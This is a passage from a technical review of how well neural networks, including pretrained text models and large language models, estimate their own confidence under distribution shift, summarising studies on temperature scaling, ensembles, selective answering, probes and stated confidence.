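The networks in the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues started from random weights and learned a single task. By 2020 researchers usually pretrained a large network on a broad collection of text or images, then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller labelled dataset for a specific task. Pretraining raised accuracy and exposed the network to far more varied data, so researchers had reason to hope that it would also stay better calibrated under shift. On many tests it did, but calibration still got worse on most unfamiliar data, and later studies revised several of the explanations researchers gave at the time.

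### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar text

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained text networks with 110 million parameters each. For comparison they used two smaller networks without such pretraining, DA (382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million). They trained every network on one dataset, then measured ECE on held-out examples from it and on a second dataset that poses the same task with different material:

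- **Inference:** decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training set was SNLI, and the unfamiliar set was MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing.
- **Paraphrase:** decide whether two sentences mean the same. The training set, QQP, has questions from the website Quora, and the unfamiliar set, TwitterPPDB, has tweets.
- **Commonsense:** pick the most plausible of four continuations. The training set was SWAG. The unfamiliar set was HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained networks.

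Each cell gives ECE on the familiar dataset, then on the unfamiliar one.

| Network | SNLI → MNLI | QQP → TwitterPPDB | SWAG → HellaSWAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA | 0.010 → 0.088 | 0.034 → 0.098 | 0.060 → 0.404 |
| ESIM | 0.013 → 0.128 | 0.037 → 0.084 | 0.070 → 0.196 |
| BERT | 0.025 → 0.070 | 0.027 → 0.085 | 0.025 → 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 0.019 → 0.036 | 0.023 → 0.096 | 0.018 → 0.119 |

Calibration got worse in all twelve cases. Pretraining showed an advantage on MNLI, where RoBERTa's ECE roughly doubled while ESIM's rose almost tenfold. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa chose the right continuation 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its ECE was nearly seven times as high as on SWAG, though still far below DA's.

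On TwitterPPDB, pretraining brought no clear advantage. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 91% to 87%, but its ECE was about as high as DA's. One possible reason is that QQP and TwitterPPDB define a paraphrase differently. Desai and Durrett describe QQP's pairs as equivalent in meaning, but say that TwitterPPDB counts tweets as paraphrases if they share a URL. That would make this partly a concept shift, and pretraining gives a network no information about the change in definition.

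Desai and Durrett then tried two remedies. One was temperature scaling, fitted on the familiar dataset. The other was label smoothing, which changes the training targets: with three labels, the network learns to give 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. The results for RoBERTa were:

| Version of RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | QQP → TwitterPPDB | SWAG → HellaSWAG |
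| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 0.019 → 0.036 | 0.023 → 0.096 | 0.018 → 0.119 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 → 0.015 | 0.009 → 0.079 | 0.008 → 0.112 |
| Label smoothing | 0.064 → 0.045 | 0.061 → 0.089 | 0.088 → 0.021 |

Temperature scaling more than halved calibration error on every familiar dataset and on MNLI, but hardly helped on HellaSWAG. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so a correction fitted on SNLI nearly suited MNLI. On SWAG it was 1.10, but on HellaSWAG it was 2.77. The gap was wider for BERT (0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG), and the correction slightly raised its ECE on HellaSWAG, from 0.126 to 0.128. As in 2019, the correction transferred well only where the best temperature for the new data was about the same.

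### Underconfidence that looked like robustness

Label smoothing had the opposite pattern. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG by a factor of 5.6 but made it five times worse on SWAG. It also made ECE slightly worse on MNLI, where the shift was milder than on HellaSWAG.

Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose a shift adds 0.10 to the calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy). A network with no gap on in-distribution data becomes overconfident by 0.10. If the network was instead underconfident by 0.10, the shift closes the gap. The resulting drop in ECE can look like an improvement, but the network is calibrated only for that amount of shift.

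In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier with different amounts of label smoothing and measured its ECE on ImageNet photographs at five levels of corruption. The best amount of smoothing differed at each level. But after temperature scaling on clean photographs, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level. Smoothing had lowered the network's average confidence without improving how its confidence responded to corruption.

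The same effect later appeared in networks that nobody had set out to make underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found that they were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs that other researchers collected later by the original procedure, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

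Temperature scaling corrected the models' underconfidence on familiar data, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. But that underconfidence had offset the effect of the shift, and at the highest level of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. In 2019, temperature scaling had improved calibration on corrupted photographs and worsened it only on advertisement clicks, so this result was a new reason for caution. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a correction fitted only on familiar data. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this correction had the lowest ECE or tied for it, although its gains in negative log-likelihood were less consistent.

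### Comparing networks and comparing corrections

Minderer and colleagues ran the label-smoothing test as a side experiment. Their main experiment compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is a set of networks that share a design and a training recipe. They tested the classifiers on corrupted photographs and ImageNet-V2, on drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet objects, and on photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet misclassified them.

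Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, did best. The Vision Transformer applies the architecture of language models to patches of an image. Neither family relies on convolutions, the small local filters that ResNets use. Both were accurate and well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their ECE rose more slowly than that of other families as corruption increased. Minderer and colleagues judged that for these networks, losing accuracy under shift was probably a bigger practical problem than losing calibration.

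Minderer and colleagues also found that model families that were well calibrated on ImageNet were generally well calibrated on the naturally shifted sets. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration under shift, but they had compared ways of correcting or averaging the same network, not different networks.

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every photograph, so a low ECE obtained this way is weak evidence that a network will be well calibrated on other kinds of photographs. The differences between network families remained after temperature scaling, so they must come from something else, perhaps from how closely confidence follows the difficulty of each photograph. A network whose confidence drops on difficult photographs of a familiar kind is more likely to lose confidence on blurred ones too. On the shifted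 sets, networks that stayed more accurate also tended to be better calibrated.

Within most model families, the larger networks had slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones on ordinary photographs after temperature scaling, but lower ECE under severe corruption. The 2019 warning therefore still applied to choosing a network within a family, because picking the one with the lowest ECE on ordinary photographs would have tended to give the wrong one for severe shift.

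The evidence on pretraining data is mixed. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs on ImageNet were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. In *Plex*, a benchmark of 40 image and text datasets, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that networks pretrained on the largest image collection were consistently better calibrated. The two results are compatible because Tran and colleagues used Vision Transformers, left the probabilities uncorrected and included shifted data. Their result could therefore reflect differences in average confidence that temperature scaling removes, or benefits that appear only under shift.

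Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families, because the amount of data and the size of the network did not explain them. Hekler and colleagues later found evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They fine-tuned several networks on four kinds of medical image and found that the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for all the networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on corrupted ImageNet photographs. They concluded that the earlier robustness came from the training, especially from extensive pretraining on similar images. Good calibration on shifted web photographs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on subjects that were rare in the pretraining data.

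Measurement error can also produce a false link between accuracy and calibration. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 25 cases, chance alone will make the observed success rate differ from the true rate by about 0.08 on average if the true rate is 0.5, and by about 0.05 if it is 0.9. ECE counts these differences as calibration error, so with few cases per bin a less accurate network looks worse calibrated. Among the ResNets that Minderer and colleagues tested, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated.

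### Deciding when to answer

A lower ECE does not necessarily make a classifier more useful. Minderer and colleagues compared a large ResNet with a small one whose ECE was slightly lower (by 0.009) but whose error rate was 8 percentage points higher. They assumed that a user could reject low-confidence predictions, with a fixed penalty for each rejection. The large ResNet was the better choice unless the user rejected more than about 70% of predictions.

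Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied the same decision for text. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, where it learned to answer questions by marking the answer in a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on sets made up half of SQuAD questions and half of questions from one of five other datasets, which were built from sources such as news articles and web snippets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only between 18% and 48% of those from the other datasets.

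The measure was coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping a chosen accuracy on those answers. To find it, an evaluator sorts the questions by confidence and lowers the confidence threshold until accuracy on the accepted answers falls to the chosen level, such as 80%.

Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict whether each answer was correct. This calibrator had seven inputs: the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained one version only on SQuAD questions and another on an equal mixture of questions from SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test. The figures below are averages over all 20 pairings of the five datasets.

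| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Raw probability, after also training BERT on some unfamiliar data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and some unfamiliar data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout passes | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout, SQuAD and some unfamiliar data | 60.0% | 35.0% |
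| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator trained on some unfamiliar data covered 7.9 percentage points more questions than the raw probability. Using a calibrator at all accounted for about two thirds of that gain, and the unfamiliar examples added the remaining 2.4 points. Dropout alone did slightly better than either calibrator without dropout, but it requires running BERT 30 times per question.

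Raw probabilities did poorly because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the test. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A threshold set above 0.6 to reject those unfamiliar questions also rejects SQuAD questions that the model would usually have answered correctly. When miscalibration differs between groups, confidence therefore ranks answers less well across the mixture, even if it ranks them well within each group. This also explains why the calibrator's advantage almost vanished when the test questions were all from SQuAD or all unfamiliar.

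Part of the calibrator's success came from passage length, a crude clue that differs a lot between the datasets. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The calibrator also transferred best between similar datasets. Training it on TriviaQA helped on SearchQA and vice versa, as both use web snippets, but training it on any other dataset didn't help much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When labelled examples from the new source were available, training BERT on them worked better than training a calibrator on them.

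Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the grading. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the most confident answers graded as wrong and found that 62 were valid alternatives or differed from the reference answer only in where the marked text began or ended.

Later work on images supports the idea of fitting a correction with some unfamiliar data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new camera locations. When fitting temperature scaling and other corrections, they added photographs of textures unrelated to the tasks. For single networks this gave the best calibration under shift, but it often worsened calibration on familiar data. The textures belong to none of the classes, so they probably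 lower the fitted confidence in general, in which case some of the benefit again comes from deliberate underconfidence.

### Whether ensembles kept their lead on natural shifts

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets published in 2021, records shifts that occurred in practice, unlike the mostly artificial tests of 2019. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared a wide range of uncertainty methods on six of the datasets. In three, pretrained convolutional networks classified animals in photographs from new camera traps, buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, and cells from new laboratory batches. On these three datasets, ensembles outperformed single networks by a wide margin in both accuracy and calibration.

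On the two text datasets, toxic comments and product reviews, ensembles of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is largely because fine-tuning starts all the members from the same pretrained weights and leaves them at nearly the same solution, so averaging their predictions changes little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks also started from shared pretrained weights, and their ensembles did help. The failure could also be specific to DistilBERT, the only text architecture in the study.

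The pretrained model a network starts from does seem to matter, though. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks, drawn at random from a pool that included fine-tuned versions of several pretrained models. These ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data and gave the best results in the study. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better under shift than applying it to the average. Adding texture photographs often made the ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough. Seligmann and colleagues likewise found that ensembling networks that were already fairly well calibrated tended to produce underconfidence.

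The lead also depends on what else could be done with the same computation. In the Plex experiments, moving up one network size took about four times as much computation, the same as running an ensemble of four smaller networks. The larger network tended to beat the ensemble, so Tran and colleagues favoured a kind of ensemble that needs less computation because its members share most of their weights. The comparison between the larger network and the ensemble of four used ImageNet accuracy and a score that combined many measures of reliability, so it does not settle which is better calibrated.

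Ensembles had a clearer advantage on weather data. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, trained models on measurements from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates, then tested them on measurements from May to July in snowy and polar ones. The models were collections of decision trees rather than neural networks. An ensemble of ten predicted the type of precipitation correctly 68.2% of the time in familiar conditions and 46.7% in the shifted ones, compared with 66.7% and 44.5% for a single model. Malinin and colleagues scored accuracy and the ranking of errors together, and did not measure calibration separately. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, measured calibration for the temperature forecasts by comparing the typical size of the errors with the size the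 model predicted. The difference averaged 1.08 times the predicted size for the ensemble and 3.55 times for a single model. The ensemble's predictions of its own errors were therefore much better, but still far off.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. They left out one group of patients at a time, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and then tested whether the models were more uncertain about that group than about familiar patients. Almost every method, including ensembles, failed to distinguish the groups, except when the group left out was newborns, who differed most from the rest. This tests detection rather than calibration, because a model's confidence should not fall in an unfamiliar group if it predicts deaths equally well there.

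That defence does not apply to their other test, in which they multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by factors of up to 10,000, as a data-entry error might. Most models, including the standard ensembles, became *more* certain as the value grew. A likely reason is that these networks extrapolate almost linearly, so an enormous input produces an extreme output and a probability close to 0 or 1. Averaging several networks helps little if they all extrapolate in the same direction.

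## 2022 to 2024: language models judging their own answers on unfamiliar subjects

Most of the networks in the earlier tests chose from a short list of labels, so every answer came with a probability. Large language models write free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They assign a probability to each possible next token, but this is the probability of a particular wording, and a correct answer can usually be worded in several ways.

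Suppose a model is certain that the answer is New York. It might write "New York City" with probability 0.5, "New York" with 0.3 and "NYC" with 0.2. All three are right, but none has a probability above 0.5. A longer answer also tends to have a lower probability, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35.

### Five sources of confidence

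When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the token probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, researchers usually take the average or the lowest token probability. This reduces the effect of length, but an answer can still score low because the probability is divided among different ways of wording it.

**The probability that the answer is true.** A second prompt shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is

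$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

This avoids the problem of alternative wordings, since only two replies count.

With **stated confidence**, the model writes out a number such as 80% or a word such as "high". Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Language models learn from human writing, so there is little reason to expect their stated confidence to be well calibrated without further training.

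**Sample agreement** measures confidence by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and taking the share of answers that match its main answer. Often a second language model decides which answers match. However, a model can keep repeating the same mistake. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. Sample agreement would give Caerleon a confidence of 0.97.

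A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. A related method, fine-tuned confidence, also adjusts the model's weights to improve this prediction.

| Source | Access needed | Extra computation per answer | Labelled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | token probabilities | none | no |
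| P(True) | token probabilities | one short call | no, but examples help |
| Stated confidence | text only | one short call or less | no |
| Sample agreement | text only | often ten or more calls, plus matching | no |
| Probe | activations | very little | yes |
| Fine-tuned confidence | usually weights | one short call | yes |

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" do not reliably indicate these requirements. Kapoor and colleagues call token probabilities black-box, while Lin and colleagues group them with white-box signals in their 2026 survey.

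### From multiple choice to "do I know this?"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions, both on large question sets covering many subjects and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

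These results depended on the question format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter, and much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". The model was biased against choosing that option, even after seeing 20 solved examples. Good calibration on familiar subjects therefore did not guarantee good calibration on the same subjects when the form of the question changed.

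The team then had models judge their own answers with P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and LAMBADA, a set of passages in which the model supplies a missing word. With a fixed prompt of six general examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but its values were poorly calibrated. For instance, almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. Reasonable calibration required labelled examples from the task at hand. The models were given 20, which improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

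A separate score, called P(IK) for "I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They added an output for the score and fine-tuned the whole model with it. They trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

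The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
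| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained score ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked trivia questions. But its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. Most of this difference probably comes from worse calibration, because the ranking was already close to perfect. On LAMBADA, both ranking and calibration were worse. The score was low for every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

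Most of the miscalibration on new tasks was underconfidence, whereas image classifiers usually became overconfident under shift. The direction was not stable, though. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, the trivia-only score was mostly underconfident and the four-task score was overconfident. Training on more tasks improved calibration there overall, but an operator couldn't have assumed that the remaining error would have the same sign. (The Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should, because the model failed most of those problems and low scores were usually right.)

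P(IK) did respond sensibly to some changes it had not encountered in training. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On GSM8K, correct hints raised P(IK), and hints taken from other problems lowered it. Wrong hints also raised it, though by less than correct ones, so they partly misled the model.

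A model's P(IK), its estimated probability of answering a question correctly, could reflect its own knowledge or a general sense of which questions are hard. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions only B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. The scores contain some information about the particular model, but the difference between the two sets is small, at about six percentage points.

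### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to write its confidence after each answer. They used arithmetic problems because GPT-3's success rate varied widely with the operation and the number of digits. The training set covered addition, subtraction and similar tasks. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's success rate on problems of that kind. This target is rough, since an easy problem of a hard kind, such as 10 × 10, gets too low a target.

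They then tested the model on two sets of problems without further training:

- **Multiply-divide** has harder operations, such as multiplication, remainders and percentages.
- **Multi-answer** has questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median success rate across question types was 65% here, compared with 21% in training, so a calibrated model would have to give much higher confidences than it had learned to give.

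The comparison included GPT-3's token probabilities, a fine-tuned version of P(True), and a constant confidence equal to the best single value on the training set. Lin, Hilton and Evans measured calibration error with a form of ECE in which each bin held the same number of answers.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier / ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier / ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
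| Token probabilities, no training | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

The ranking of methods almost reversed between the two sets. Stated confidence was clearly best on Multi-answer, but it had the worst ECE on Multiply-divide, behind even the constant.

A stricter benchmark is the Brier score for always forecasting the true success rate. Subtracting the constant's squared calibration error from its Brier score gives this benchmark, because a constant has no resolution. The result is about 0.244 on Multi-answer and 0.146 on Multiply-divide. Stated confidence beat the benchmark on Multi-answer and narrowly missed it on Multiply-divide. Token probabilities missed it by a wide margin on Multi-answer but beat it by a wide margin on Multiply-divide.

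Token probabilities failed on Multi-answer for the reason shown in the New York example. A model asked for any number below 100 could spread its probability over 99 correct answers and give each about 0.01, which is far too low a confidence for a correct answer. Multiply-divide questions each have one correct answer, so this problem mostly disappears.

In a second experiment, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on Multiply-divide instead, and the ECE of its stated confidence on Multi-answer rose from 0.164 to 0.407. GPT-3 rarely succeeded at Multiply-divide, so the training data contained almost no confidences above 50%, but most Multi-answer tasks called for them. The fine-tuned model seemed to write only numbers that had appeared in its training data. A model trained on hard tasks may therefore be unable to state a suitable confidence on easy ones.

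Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether GPT-3 had simply learned that long numbers are hard. They fitted a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It had Brier scores of 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. A version of GPT-3 that expressed confidence with five words instead of numbers did better, scoring 0.290 and 0.127. GPT-3 had therefore learned more than these surface clues, although the word version's advantage on Multi-answer was tiny.

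This training taught the model to imitate fixed targets. Lin, Hilton and Evans noted that reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule would be more principled, and other researchers later took up that approach.

### Preference training and token probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train chat models further on people's judgements of which replies are better. This preference training rewards replies that people like, but doesn't require the model's probabilities to match its success rates. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before preference training and less well calibrated after it.

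Later experiments found the same effect in open models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. The original model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version that also received preference training. Unlike the preference-trained version, the first two were trained with a proper loss, an objective that rewards honest probabilities as a proper scoring rule does.

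Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration in their preference-trained models on three evaluations. This correction transferred better than those for BERT, whose best temperature varied greatly between datasets, probably because preference training had made the probabilities too extreme by a similar amount on each evaluation. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model as a reference and reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0% without labelled answers.

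Calibration also varied greatly between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. Of the answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability, 55% were correct.

### Do probes transfer?

Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, using ten datasets and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The predictions were better at some positions in the text than at others. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activations at "Hartford" predicted correctness better than those at the end of the sentence. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with each method applied to the answer itself and each probe tested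 on the dataset it was trained on.

| Method | Trivia | Pronouns (Winobias) | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Most of this advantage vanished on other datasets. Probes usually still ranked answers better than chance, but rarely better than the token scores, which require no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have no single internal signal of truth that works across tasks.

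The study's method favored the probes in two ways. The researchers chose the layer and token position that worked best on the target dataset, which an operator without labelled answers could not do. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, recording an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. An operator would not know that the ranking had reversed and would tend to send correct answers to review instead of incorrect ones. The study did not measure calibration.

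An earlier test had a similar result. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes probes that detected unsupported statements when models wrote text based on source material. Probes trained on some of these tasks did not work on others. The paper offers two explanations. Each probe may have learned accidental features of its dataset, in which case training on many tasks might help, or there may be no consistent signal.

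Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, covering subjects such as science, reading comprehension and common sense. They used these as training data to compare a probe on an unchanged model with fine-tuned confidence, which used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. In the best version, the model learned to answer a written question about whether its answer was correct, which amounts to a trained P(True).

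The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, given both as multiple choice and with the options removed. The training data contained almost no social science, yet fine-tuned confidence worked about as well on social science as on other subjects. It also transferred between the two formats. After training on multiple choice, it did better on open questions than a probe trained on open questions. The probe did not transfer well from multiple choice to open questions.

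About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. Penalizing changes to the model's original predictions mattered more for calibration, reducing average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.716.

The hardest shift was to programming, which the training data did not include. The models attempted 62 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each cell below gives the figure for P(True) first without fine-tuning, then with it. Kapoor and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on the original mixture of datasets in both cases.

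| Model | Problems solved | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 → 0.800 | 0.410 → 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 → 0.851 | 0.702 → 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 → 0.702 | 0.527 → 0.561 |

Fine-tuning improved ranking for all three models but worsened calibration for two of them. LLaMA-2 7B solved only two problems (3.2%), and its ECE of 0.464 means its average confidence was between 0.4 and 0.5. The sample is small, however, and this model's AUROC depends entirely on how its two correct answers ranked against the others.

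### Why the two 2024 studies disagree

Both studies found that a probe on an unchanged model transfers poorly, so they disagree less than they appear to. Kapoor and colleagues got their good results by also changing the model's weights.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 16 datasets, while Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one. A classifier trained only on trivia can succeed by learning which trivia topics are hard, but that doesn't help it judge answers about what a pronoun refers to. To test how much a classifier can learn from the questions alone, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in their training data with wrong ones and kept the original correctness labels. The resulting classifier was about as good as a probe, though much worse than full fine-tuning. Some of a probe's apparent skill may therefore come from recognising hard questions.

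Kadavath and colleagues had already found that training on four tasks instead of one raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752. But they too fine-tuned the whole model, so their result does not show whether more varied data would be enough to make an ordinary probe work on unfamiliar subjects.

The tests also differed in difficulty. MMLU was a fairly mild shift because several of the 16 training datasets contain general-knowledge or science questions, while moving from trivia to pronouns is a large shift. The studies also used different standards for success. Orgad and colleagues asked whether a probe beat the best token score. When testing on new formats and on code, Kapoor and colleagues compared fine-tuning with an untrained P(True), which ranked answers less well than token scores on most of the datasets in Orgad and colleagues' study.

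Fine-tuned Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right more accurately than LLaMA-2 7B did. This complicates the idea that these methods depend on information only the model has about itself, and it fits the small difference between models A and B in 2022. It also means an operator can train an open model to judge a closed model's answers. Researchers have since also tried probes on agents' tool calls.

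### Which signals lost ranking and which lost calibration

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. How each signal failed is more likely to remain relevant, because the failure depends on what the signal measures and how researchers trained it.

| Signal | Change | Ranking | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | ten datasets, one model | AUROC from 0.48 to 0.87 | not measured |
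| Token probabilities | several correct answers | not measured | poor, underconfident |
| P(True), untrained | no examples from the task | mostly kept | poor |
| P(IK) | trivia to arithmetic | kept | poor |
| P(IK) | trivia to LAMBADA | mostly lost | very poor |
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | new kinds of arithmetic | not measured | worse than in training |
| Probe | one dataset to another | mostly no better than token scores | not measured |
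| Fine-tuned confidence | questions to programming | better than untrained P(True) | better for one model, worse for two |

Where researchers measured both, ranking usually survived better than calibration, which is the pattern that label shift produces.

Ranking fails when the signal behind it stops being informative. Kadavath and colleagues found that on programming problems, disagreement between samples became a worse predictor of failure as models grew, because larger models wrote several different programs that all worked. They measured disagreement in the programs' text; comparing outputs would avoid that problem, but only for tasks where someone can run the answer. On ordinary open-ended questions, Kapoor and colleagues found that sample agreement could be well calibrated but ranked answers very weakly. Stated confidence ranked them fairly well but was poorly calibrated, even after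 temperature scaling.

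## 2025 to 2026: language models trained to report confidence and tested on new subjects

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence by training it to imitate fixed targets. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

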